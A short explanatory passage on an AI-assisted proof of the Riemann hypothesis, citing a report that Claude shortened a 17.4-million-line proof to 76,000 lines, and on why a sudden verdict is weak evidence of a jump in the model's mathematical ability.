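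A correct proof may still disappoint someone who wants to understand why the theorem is true. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. This made the proof easier to study, without changing whether the hypothesis was true.

The verdict on the Riemann hypothesis changed overnight because a proof is not valid until its last gap is closed. The sudden change is weak evidence of how quickly Claude had improved at mathematics. An AI system could improve steadily for years before it completed a proof. To find out whether its ability had jumped, researchers would have to test successive models on many problems of increasing difficulty.
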